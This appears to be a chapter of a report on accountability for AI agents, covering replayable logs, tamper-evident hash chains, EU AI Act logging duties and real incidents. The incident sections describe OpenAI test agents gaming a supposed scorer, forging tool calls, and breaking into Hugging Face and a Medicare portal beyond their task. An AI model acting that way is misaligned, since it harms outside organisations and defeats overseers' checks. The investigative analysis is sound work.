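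An agent's stated reasoning is better evidence that a factor influenced its decision than that the factor didn't. If the agent wrote that it was escalating a case because of the customer's nationality, the operator would need to investigate a serious problem, and anyone with access to the agent could test the claim by changing the nationality and running it again. If the reasoning never mentioned nationality, the operator would need to run the same test before telling the customer that it had played no part. Asking the agent afterwards why it escalated the case doesn't replace the test, because its answer is newly sampled from a different context.

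## Logs and what they must contain

Nearly every test in the earlier sections depends on data the company saved on Friday evening. Investigators need the context to delete a passage from it and measure the effect, and they need the random number 0.75 to check whether the current refund policy would have changed the result for this customer.

How much a company must save depends on what the log is for. To show what the agent told a customer, the company needs the exact output, the time and proof of delivery. To replay the run, it also needs all the inputs to the model and the sampler, plus the tool results. To find where a run went wrong, it needs the intermediate steps, even without a replay. To show who allowed the agent to escalate without a look-up, it needs names and dates, which technical detail can't replace.

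### Item by item

Hydari and Iqbal recommend logging an agent's whole path, because the final answer often doesn't show where runs diverged. Their list starts with the constructed context and ends with the update to the agent's state. The table below adds versions, sampling details and approvals, and applies the list to the support agent.

| Item | Entry for Friday's run | What nobody can establish later without it |
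|---|---|---|
| Constructed context | The full text sent to the model, including the retrieved refund policy | Whether the agent had the outdated policy or the current one |
| Model and software versions | The model requested, the model that answered, and the versions of the parser and serving software | Whether an update changed the agent's behaviour |
| Sampler type and settings | One number per token on a line from 0 to 1; temperature 1 | How likely escalation was, and which counterfactual method applies |
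| Seed or random numbers | 0.75 at the deciding step | Whether a small change would have altered this particular result |
| Output | The exact tokens, including "refund dispute" | What the agent wrote, since a rerun may differ |
| Parsed action | Escalate the case | Whether the model or the parser was at fault |
| Tool call and result | The call, its arguments, and the reply that the case was in the queue | What the agent knew when it took its next step |
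| Checks | Each rule or filter that ran, with its score and threshold | Whether a safeguard failed or never ran |
| Retries | Every rejected attempt | How many draws the program took before it accepted one |
| Approvals | No approval required; the name of the manager who set that rule | Who could have stopped the action |
| State changes | Case unassigned from Friday evening to Monday morning | When the delay began and how long it lasted |

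Retries are easy to overlook. Suppose a bug makes the parser reject half of all look-up calls, and the program samples again after each rejection. At a temperature of 1, this halves the weight of look-ups to 0.319, while the other three actions keep their weights of 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Escalation's share of accepted outputs rises from 20 to 30 percent (0.202 / 0.682), although the model hasn't changed. If the log holds only accepted outputs, an engineer will probably blame the model.

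Rejected attempts use up random numbers. If the program accepted the third attempt and all three shared one generator, an engineer who restarts from the seed will reproduce the first attempt. The log must therefore record a seed for each attempt, or the generator's state when the attempt began. Even then, the replay may still differ on a server whose arithmetic depends on other requests.

Kainan and Hershman (2026), who work at the software company JFrog, propose a log format for coding agents in *Agentic process evidence*. It has one field for the model the program requested and another for the model that produced the response. The two can differ because a general model name may point to a new dated version from one week to the next. But both fields are optional, and the format has no dedicated field for temperature or seed, so an agent's log could follow the format fully and still be useless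 for replay.

Logs must record the threshold used for each check as well as the result. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on accountability for language models, argues that someone should justify and record the choice of threshold at which a detector flags an answer. If an entry says only "passed", a reader can't tell whether somebody loosened the threshold a week earlier to clear a backlog.

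An operator that rents its model can't fill in every row. The developer or cloud host usually knows the sampler type and the serving software, and may not share the seed. The operator can still estimate how likely escalation was by sending the saved context to the model a few hundred times, but only while the developer offers that version, so it should do this within days of a serious complaint.

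### Who approved what

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a guide from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that companies often treat an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It calls for a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority to decide, the conditions that trigger intervention, the escalation route, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

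Kainan and Hershman's format requires an accountable owner for each process, but reviewers are optional. In their worked example, the owner and the reviewer have the same email address. The log would correctly record that a person reviewed the work, even though nobody independent of the owner had looked at it.

A recorded review may have had no power to stop anything. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which can end in a recorded rejection while the action goes ahead, from an effective gate, which changes what the program can do next. To tell them apart, an investigator needs to know when the reviewer decided, when the action ran, and whether the program could have run it regardless of the decision. The log should also include what the reviewer saw, because her approval of a one-line summary is poor evidence that she knew about an outdated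 policy 3,000 words into the context.

### How much space a log takes

A short run needs little storage. Suppose the support agent calls the model three times, the first context has 4,000 tokens, each later one is 300 tokens longer, and each output has 100 tokens. At about four bytes per token of English text:

- The three contexts (12,900 tokens) take about 52 kilobytes.
- The outputs (300 tokens) take 1.2 kilobytes.
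- One eight-byte random number per output token takes 2.4 kilobytes.
- Tool results, settings, times and names might take another 5 kilobytes.

The total is about 60 kilobytes. A million such runs a month would produce 360 gigabytes in six months, which fits on one ordinary hard disk.

Two choices can make the log much larger. Saving all the Gumbel noise, instead of just the generator's state, takes about 200 kilobytes per output token for a vocabulary of 50,000, or 60 megabytes for the run. In a long run of 100 calls that each add 300 tokens, saving the whole context at every call takes 7.5 megabytes, compared with 135 kilobytes for saving only what is new. But many agents shorten or summarise old parts of the context during long runs, and the log must then include those edits too.

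For most operators, the cost of disk space is a weak reason to keep an incomplete log. Privacy and the work of protecting the data are better reasons to keep less.

### Protection against alteration

A log is weak evidence if the company under suspicion could have edited it. The usual protection is a hash chain. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a short number, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same number. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do, the hash of each row covers the row's content, its position and the hash of the row before:

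$$h_n = \text{SHA-256}(h_{n-1},\, n,\, e_n)$$

Here $e_n$ is the content of row *n*. If someone changes row 3 of a five-row log from "denied" to "escalated", the stored hash of row 3 no longer matches its content. If they replace that hash too, row 4 no longer matches, because its hash was computed from the old one. The program described in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* recomputes the chain from a fixed starting value and reports the first row that doesn't match.

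An administrator with full access can defeat this by recomputing every hash from row 3 onwards. He can also delete the last two rows, since the first three still form a valid chain. The operator can solve both problems by sending its newest hash, which is only 32 bytes long, to an independent party every hour. Any later rewriting of earlier rows will then conflict with that party's copy. *aiAuthZ* suggests storage that nobody can overwrite or a public transparency log, while *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses a blockchain. An auditor's own records would work just as well for most disputes.

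Neither method shows that the log was complete or true to begin with. Kainan and Hershman make the same point about digital signatures. A valid signature shows only who produced a record and that nobody has changed it since. If the operator never recorded that the queue was unstaffed, the chain will still verify.

The agent can also cause a false entry. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The review found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. A program that copies the agent's text into the log would record such calls as if they had happened. The entry should come from the tool, and the agent shouldn't have access to the log.

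### Handoffs between companies

Suppose the operator outsources disputed refunds, and its agent passes the case to a payment company's agent. The customer wrote that she needed the money by Saturday, but the operator's agent sent only "refund dispute, order A173". The operator's log shows a prompt handoff on Friday evening. The payment company's log shows a routine case handled within its usual three working days. Each company followed its own rules, and only the message between them shows that the operator's agent left out the deadline.

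An opinion piece in Observer illustrates the same problem with a chain of medical AI agents that results in a patient getting the wrong drug. Each company has a record showing that it was not at fault, but no record captures what one system passed to the next, and the patient blames whichever company she can see. The piece calls for a shared standard for what to record at a handoff, but argues that incentives are a bigger obstacle than engineering because a record of the handoff also shows who is to blame.

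The engineering behind such logs has a long history, which *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing groups of agents, traces to PeerReview. In PeerReview, computers sign every message into tamper-evident logs that other computers check. An auditor can then link a detected fault to the computer responsible, and the logs always provide evidence to clear a computer that behaved correctly. A later system, CSAR, extended this kind of accountability to randomized programs by logging their inputs and random choices.

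For the two companies, this would mean a shared case number, a signed copy of the exact message, and a signed receipt from the recipient. The operator couldn't claim to have sent the deadline, and the payment company couldn't deny what it had received. PeerReview's second guarantee also weakens Observer's point about incentives, since a company that usually does its part well benefits from being able to prove it. The receipt wouldn't show whether the payment company's agent should have asked about a deadline, because there is no exact rule to check that against.

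### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's logging duties cover only high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, so they probably do not apply to a refund agent. Under the Act, the "provider" of a system is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it into service under their own name. A company that builds a hiring agent on a rented model is therefore usually both the agent's provider and its deployer, while the model's developer supplies a component.

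| Article | Who must act | Duty | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control | As long as suits the purpose, and at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control | The same |

Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the six-month minimum in both articles, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page and the text of Article 19 published by the Future of Life Institute.

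These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's high-risk list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Chaturvedi and colleagues write that the high-risk duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but that was the original date for the listed uses. Under the full text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system already in service by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. The provision doesn't settle whether replacing the model with a newer version counts as a significant change.

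Article 12 of the Act requires logs to record events that help to identify risks, monitor the system after its release and supervise its operation. It names specific data only for remote biometric identification. The appliedAI Institute's guide for engineers, *Record-keeping*, notes that the Act doesn't specify what to record for other systems. The Act doesn't require logs to include the temperature, seed, sampler type or token probabilities, and *Agent Flight Recorder* adds that Article 12 doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection either. A hiring agent's log could therefore comply even if nobody could use it to replay a rejected application.

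The words "under its control" narrow the duty further. If the developer of a rented model keeps the seed, the company that runs the hiring agent has no seed to retain. Article 25(4) of the Act offers a partial remedy by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A provider could use that agreement to obtain sampling records, though the supplier may object that Article 12 doesn't require them.

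*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that Article 14, on human oversight, requires more than Article 12's recording duty. A bare log may satisfy part of that duty and still not show that a person could have understood and overridden the decision. On this reading, a company that logs only the legal minimum may struggle later to prove that its oversight worked. The argument is plausible, but it remains an interpretation until a regulator or court adopts it.

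The 2026 regulation also lets the EU's AI Office order companies to retain any data it needs to check compliance. This applies to systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and to AI in very large online platforms and search engines. An investigator could use this power to preserve details that the ordinary duty doesn't specify, if the order comes before the company deletes them.

### Technical standards

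Standards could specify what the Act leaves open, but companies can't yet rely on them. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches the logging duties to ISO/IEC 24970, the international standards project on AI system logging, and to ISO/IEC 42001, a general standard for managing AI in organisations. The July 2026 regulation cites delays in preparing standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, and tells the Commission to request the missing standards without undue delay.

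The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, has a draft format for agent logs, with hash chains and optional signatures. The draft has no official standing until the organisation approves it. *AUDITA* notes that the draft maps its records to the AI Act's logging article but assumes a single writer and has no receipts, so it wouldn't solve the handoff problem. Kainan and Hershman also find no widely adopted standard for tracing what agents did.

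### Privacy and the ChatGPT logs

A complete log of the support agent's run includes the customer's message, her account history and perhaps a remark about her rent. *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, a post on the German data-protection blog datenschutz notizen, treats the six-month minimum as a baseline for planning how long to keep such data. But a court can require much more, as one did in OpenAI's dispute with *The New York Times*.

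The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI normally removed those within 30 days, and it objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises to people who had nothing to do with the case. The duty to preserve new logs ended in September 2025. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

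Logs like these are hard to replace because ChatGPT's outputs are randomly sampled. Rerunning old prompts to find out how often it had given users the newspaper's articles would produce new outputs, possibly from a newer model. A random sample of old conversations is well suited to estimating that rate. If 20 million randomly chosen conversations contained no copied article, the true rate would be below about one in 6.7 million, at 95 percent confidence.

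A sample does not help the customer with the missed rent payment, who needs the record of her own case. An operator could therefore keep a small random sample for years to measure rates, and keep full records for six months, or longer for any case with a complaint. It would then have far less personal data to hand over. Removing names from the sample helps only partly, because people often identify themselves in what they write.

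Operators can also delete content without breaking a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* stores encrypted messages and chains only a hash of their content. When the retention period ends, the program erases the encrypted messages but keeps the rows, so an auditor can still verify when the agent acted and what the system decided. However, the remaining hashes can reveal short messages, because anyone can hash a list of likely messages and look for a match, unless the program adds a secret random value before hashing. Nobody can replay the run once the context is gone.

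### Sequence and reasons

Sceptics doubt that logs explain much. Friday's log would show the order of events, but not why the model scored escalation as it did. Observer concedes that it may be impossible to reconstruct why a model produced particular words. Jarmak says that even when a coding agent's change has passed its tests and reached a reviewer, the record may not establish whether another run would give the same result or whether the reviewer saw the riskiest decisions.

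A log can also protect the company that keeps it, because the company decides what to record. It could produce thousands of rows showing that every filter ran, but none showing how the review queue was staffed on weekends. A judge or customer who sees so much detail may assume that the company was careful.

The first objection holds for logs of final outputs, but it is weaker for a log that lets an engineer replay the case with the current refund policy. A replay tests a claimed cause, which is often what the customer and the company disagree about, though it doesn't reveal everything that happened inside the model.

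The reply to the second objection is that many logs taken together can weaken the operator's defense. If they showed that forty earlier customers had waited from Friday to Monday, the operator could hardly claim that it could not have foreseen the forty-first case. Companies may respond by recording less, so the value of logs to claimants depends heavily on whether the law lets them demand the records and what a court infers when records are missing.

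It also helps if someone besides the operator has a copy of the log. *Right to History* (2026) argues that people are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of what agents do on their own hardware. The support agent runs on the company's machines, so the argument doesn't directly apply. The operator could still send each customer a signed copy of her case's log, with other people's data and the company's secrets removed.

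Observer proposes giving one named person the authority to change or shut down each deployed system. She would answer for the whole system, as a manager answers for a team without reading every email. The tracing condition also requires her to understand what the system does, so she would have to look at the logs regularly, including the one that shows how long escalated cases wait at weekends.

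## Investigations of real incidents

The support agent is a convenient example because it has only four possible actions and a known random number. Investigators of real incidents have had far messier records. In one 2026 case, they first had to find out whose agents were involved.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. OpenAI linked the agents to the attack only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face announced it.

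In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI describes what its staff had noticed before then:

| Date | What staff noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent was using an improvised message board, and agents were reaching the internet without permission | The activity continued |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
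| 5 July | Agents had overloaded an internal server and gained administrator-level control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the server, and the tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a breach | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
| 19 July | An alert reported unusual activity on internal systems | The investigation led to Hugging Face the next day |

The two companies made the connection by comparing records. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with its own breach. Hugging Face had also seen the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

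OpenAI admits that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Responders had seen the message board in June, but OpenAI writes that the leaders in charge of incident response did not recognize its significance in early July. This resembles the problem with the tracing condition, where one group understands the system and another is responsible for it.

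Nobody at OpenAI could have predicted that the agents would attack Hugging Face in particular. But by 5 July, the company knew that agents in this test had taken control of a server they were only supposed to download software from. This knowledge was specific enough to justify keeping the test switched off for longer.

### Reading motives from reasoning records

OpenAI also invited outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra are at METR and Greenblatt is at Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. The researchers had a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages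 and files, and about 700 of those agents had taken part in the attack.

The ExploitGym test gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof of success. Some of these tasks are unintentionally impossible. Agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had found a way to deduce the hidden data without using the flaw.

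They could have submitted it and passed. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, and wrote in their reasoning that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject an answer obtained this way. OpenAI wasn't running any such check, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool it, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort. A log of their actions alone would probably not have revealed this mistake.

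To find out why agents joined the attack, the researchers had an AI system label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or infrastructure to share | 66 |
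| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| A way to reset the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The system classified about 60 percent of the agents as mainly looking for the scorer, and about 30 percent as mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. Earlier accounts focused on the solutions. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's report describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. These accounts differ from the system's classification mostly in emphasis, since at least 86 of the 100 agents had both motives. The difference could still affect the remedy, because hiding the answers more carefully wouldn't have stopped an agent that was looking for the scorer.

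The labels may be unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, produced them, and Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check them in detail. They found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. It also made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose. But they had little choice but to use a model, because many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. They estimate that the analysis used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied for free.

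The records were also incomplete. The researchers searched the transcripts for the actions that had written 100 randomly chosen messages, and estimated from this that they had slightly over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. The forged tool calls in about 7 percent of the transcripts were small and obvious tests, but a better forgery would have been harder to spot. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, the day after agents gained enough access to its systems to alter old messages, though Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that the agents did so.

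Stated reasoning isn't always faithful, but here it contained a lot of incriminating material. Agents wrote openly about deceiving the scorer and about how the attack went beyond their task, and they didn't seem to expect a scorer to read their reasoning. The finding that they tried to fool automated checks is therefore fairly secure. The researchers found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to hide from people, but this finding is less secure because a motive can play a part without appearing in the text.

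Nobody could settle these questions by running the main model again, because OpenAI had encrypted it and restricted access after the incident. OpenAI told the researchers that its own staff couldn't use it either. The precaution was sensible, but it ruled out the most direct test, restarting agents just before they discovered the message board to see what they did without it.

### What produced the behaviour

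OpenAI attributes the incident to impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages that drew other agents in. The evidence on impossible tasks is striking. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

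$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

Training had also rewarded similar behaviour. OpenAI searched the reasoning records from training and found, for example, that an agent supposed to recreate a software library without seeing it had gained access to the original and copied it. The training process rewarded the result. In one of the training runs behind the main model, agents probed systems outside their task more often as training went on. One would expect this increase if the rewards taught the model to probe, but it doesn't show how much of the behaviour in July came from those rewards. Measuring that would require training a comparable model without them.

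The instructions and software around the model also affected its behavior. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often agents compromised systems outside their task when run with the instructions and software of its commercial coding product. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1 percent of its earlier level. In the original test, OpenAI had used lighter instructions and switched off its safety filters to measure the models' full abilities. That is a defensible way to test a model, but it left the isolation of the test environment as the main protection, and OpenAI already had evidence that the isolation was failing.

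Chance probably had little to do with whether something like this would happen. A single agent started the main message board, and different random sampling might have led it to try something else. But other agents had set up a separate board about five hours earlier, and others did the same in May. Once the attack was under way, over 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the main board for at least four hours joined in. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so something only one agent in a thousand would try was almost certain to happen.

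Individual runs differed. One agent wrote that the activity was malicious and that it should stay away. Another objected to emailing a researcher under false pretences, and the agent that had proposed the email dropped the idea. In a few transcripts, agents considered alerting a person, but none did.

OpenAI's own evidence makes it hard to accept the company's claim that the incident was an outlier resulting from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". More than a fifth of the tasks had never been solved, OpenAI had deliberately given some agents very large budgets, and agents had been leaving each other messages for two months.

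### The Medicare portal

The search for similar incidents after the Hugging Face breach turned up an earlier one. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, early on 19 June 2026 (18 June in UTC). It had already failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, and it retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal.

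OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email a day and a half later. Documents released on 23 November show that the government did not inform the Prime Minister's office or its own cybersecurity coordinator until nine days after the email was sent. The news reached the Prime Minister's office about 92 days after the breach, and 83 of those days passed before OpenAI told anyone in the government.

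The email described a "security vulnerability" that a model had found. It said OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records or personal information. This wording made the problem sound like a flaw in the agency's server. OpenAI described it very differently on 6 October, when its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had to answer questions in public at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We should have handled our responsibilities better. We are sorry."

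Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon attributed the delay to OpenAI wanting to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. He said it chose the address because staff saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact technical staff, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He said that neither the response nor this second reason was good enough. He also said that OpenAI now informs affected parties even when it has only some of the facts, and that it reported a more recent case to the New South Wales government within 48 hours.

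The hearing is a good example of accountability in Bovens's sense, because a committee with standing could ask why the notice had come so late and judge the answer. It revealed less about the cause of the breaches. OpenAI said that the model was searching for answers during an evaluation and lacked a public model's usual safeguards. The lack of safeguards explains why nothing stopped the agent, but not why it turned from research to breaking in. The claim that the agent saw no personal records is based on OpenAI's review. A government task force is examining the breaches, and the government is considering whether they broke Australian law.

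Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have learned of the breach without the email. OpenAI had the evidence all along but didn't find it for nearly two months. Logs that nobody reads can help investigators afterwards, but they don't provide a warning in time. By October, the company was using about 7,000 processors, costing more than $500,000 a day, to search roughly 50 petabytes of records for similar cases, and it had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents.

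### Faults that looked like bad luck

*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) explains why some users of Claude models received worse answers than usual in August and early September 2025. Anthropic eventually found three separate faults, all in the way it ran the models.

The first was a routing error. From 5 August, about 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic between servers, which sent many more requests to the wrong ones. The share peaked at 16 percent during one hour on 31 August.

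The second came from a faulty configuration that Anthropic deployed to some of its servers on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so an answer to an English question might contain Thai or Chinese characters. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third fault affected token selection. To save time, Anthropic's software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens before sampling. The approximation should have affected only unlikely tokens, but a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, sometimes made it drop the most likely one. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the bug. Engineers removed the workaround in late August because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

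The same fault in the support agent would be hard to recognise. At a temperature of 1, removing the look-up leaves three actions with probabilities of 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019, and rescaling them raises the chance of escalation from 20 to 56 percent (0.202 / 0.363). Each escalation would look exactly like those the agent produces when it works properly, so an engineer could find the fault only by comparing rates or by checking the sampler's choice against the model's scores.

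Small changes in a rate are hard to detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 percent of answers are normally bad, and that the routing error raises this to 20 percent for affected requests. If the error affects 0.8 percent of requests, the overall rate rises only from 5 to 5.12 percent. That increase would reach two standard errors only after about 130,000 rated answers. If the error affects 16 percent of requests, the overall rate rises to 7.4 percent, and about 330 rated answers are enough. This fits what happened at Anthropic, where the first complaints looked like normal variation in feedback and the investigation began only in late August.

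The faults also produced contradictory reports. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some people had persistent problems while others noticed nothing. The token selection bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there anyway.

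Anthropic's usual tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited when engineers could read users' conversations, especially unreported ones, so the engineers often couldn't see the answers they needed to find the bugs. Loosening the rules would have reduced privacy for millions of people whose conversations had nothing to do with the faults. Anthropic instead promised continuous quality tests on its live systems and better tools for following up complaints that users choose to send.

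Anthropic accepted responsibility for falling short of its own standard for such changes, writing "we didn't meet that bar". It didn't blame the compiler's makers, although their bug was one of the causes. It also denied ever lowering the quality of its models to cope with demand. Outsiders can't easily check that denial, because the methods for verifying a provider's outputs require a trusted copy of the model.

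### How many came down to the draw?

Counting Anthropic's three faults separately, these investigations cover five failures:

| Failure | Main causes given | What chance affected |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Training rewards, impossible tasks, weak isolation, missed warnings | Which agents acted first |
| Medicare breach | Usual safeguards absent; no full explanation | Unclear |
| Misrouted requests | Routing error and a change in traffic distribution | How the model worded each answer |
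| Foreign characters | Faulty server configuration | Which answers contained a wrong token |
| Missing likely tokens | Compiler bug, exposed by a change to the sampling code | Which of the remaining tokens appeared |

Four of the five incidents had causes in training, configuration, software or permissions, and the fifth remains partly unexplained. Nobody attributed any of them to an unlucky random sample. Even the fault in token selection was a bug that changed the probabilities on many requests. In each of the four explained incidents, somebody could have made the failure less likely without controlling any individual sample.

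The four explained failures are weak evidence about harmful outputs in general. Even if they were a random sample, the true share of failures due to bad luck could be as high as 53 percent, at 95 percent confidence. They are also far from random, because companies investigate when something affects many people or causes a scandal, and a fault with a systematic cause is much more likely to do that. Companies will rarely do more than apologize for a single bad answer, like the one that led to the missed rent payment.

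### Companies investigating themselves

The companies also decided most of what the public knows about these cases. Anthropic investigated its own servers, and OpenAI searched its own records for the Medicare breach. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government website, but nobody outside the company can easily check that either.

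The METR and Redwood investigation was more independent, but OpenAI set its scope. It covered 26 June to 13 July, so it left out the first message boards in May. It also didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour or how well OpenAI had responded. The public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account for these questions, which matter most for blame. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, although Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they point out.

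They took no payment beyond the computing credits, but they acknowledge that a report that is too unwelcome could discourage companies from inviting outsiders next time. They say this pressure influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but that they stand by their conclusions.

METR had called for broader investigations in late July, just before it agreed on this one with OpenAI. These would examine whether specific training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wants investigators to have more access and editorial freedom, like the NTSB, the US agency for transport accidents,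 has after a crash. The commenter argues that if companies refuse, the law should require this for serious incidents.

Access after an incident helps only if somebody knows that the incident happened. Hugging Face detected and announced its own breach before OpenAI knew of its involvement, so OpenAI could hardly have concealed it. Services Australia had noticed nothing, and it was up to OpenAI whether the government found out.

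## Studies of how people assign blame and handle varying outputs

An operator decides what to tell its agent, how closely to check the outputs and, after a failure, how much blame to accept. Researchers have studied how people behave in similar situations, mostly through online tasks and interviews. Their results can help predict where control will fail and whom the public will blame, but they can't establish who is responsible, because most people could be wrong about that.

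### Cheating through a machine

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. The research included 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. In the basic task, participants watched ten die rolls on a screen, reported the results and earned one cent per point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and a report of ten sixes earned 60.

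In the first study, the researchers randomly divided 597 people in the US into four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others had a simple program report for them, and each group instructed it differently:

- With rules, participants stated which number the program should report for each possible roll.
- With examples, they trained it on one of three sets of past reports, which were honest, sometimes inflated or all sixes.
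- With a goal, they set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

A second study let its 801 participants choose whether to delegate. About half did, and the study's results for delegation cover only those people.

| Who reported, and how | Honest participants | 95% interval, first study | 95% interval, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
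| The program, from rules | about 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| The program, from examples | about 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| The program, from a goal | about 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

In the first study, the odds of cheating were 12.6 times as high with examples or a goal as with rules or self-reporting. In the second, they were 20.1 times as high.

The figure for the dial probably includes some people who were indifferent to the setting. Only one of the seven positions counted as honest, so random settings would have counted as honest 14 percent of the time, which is close to the observed rate. But random settings would also have produced maximum cheating only 14 percent of the time, and the Max Planck summary implies that at least 28 percent of the group chose it. The main results also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories.

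Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's reluctance to see themselves as dishonest. A vague instruction makes it easier to avoid seeing oneself that way, because the machine works out the lie and the person never has to state it. This can't be the whole explanation, since people who wrote explicit rules also cheated more than those who reported for themselves, which the researchers had not expected. Participants' ratings of how guilty and how responsible they felt showed no clear pattern. The experiments therefore show that people behaved as if they felt less responsible, but not whether they actually felt that way.

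People cheated most with the dial, which gave them tighter control over their earnings, so uncertainty about the result probably wasn't the main temptation either. The dial fixed the total exactly, and the program then changed randomly chosen reports until they added up to it. The program trained on examples adjusted the reports at random without a fixed seed, so its results were less predictable. People may not have known how precisely the dial worked, however.

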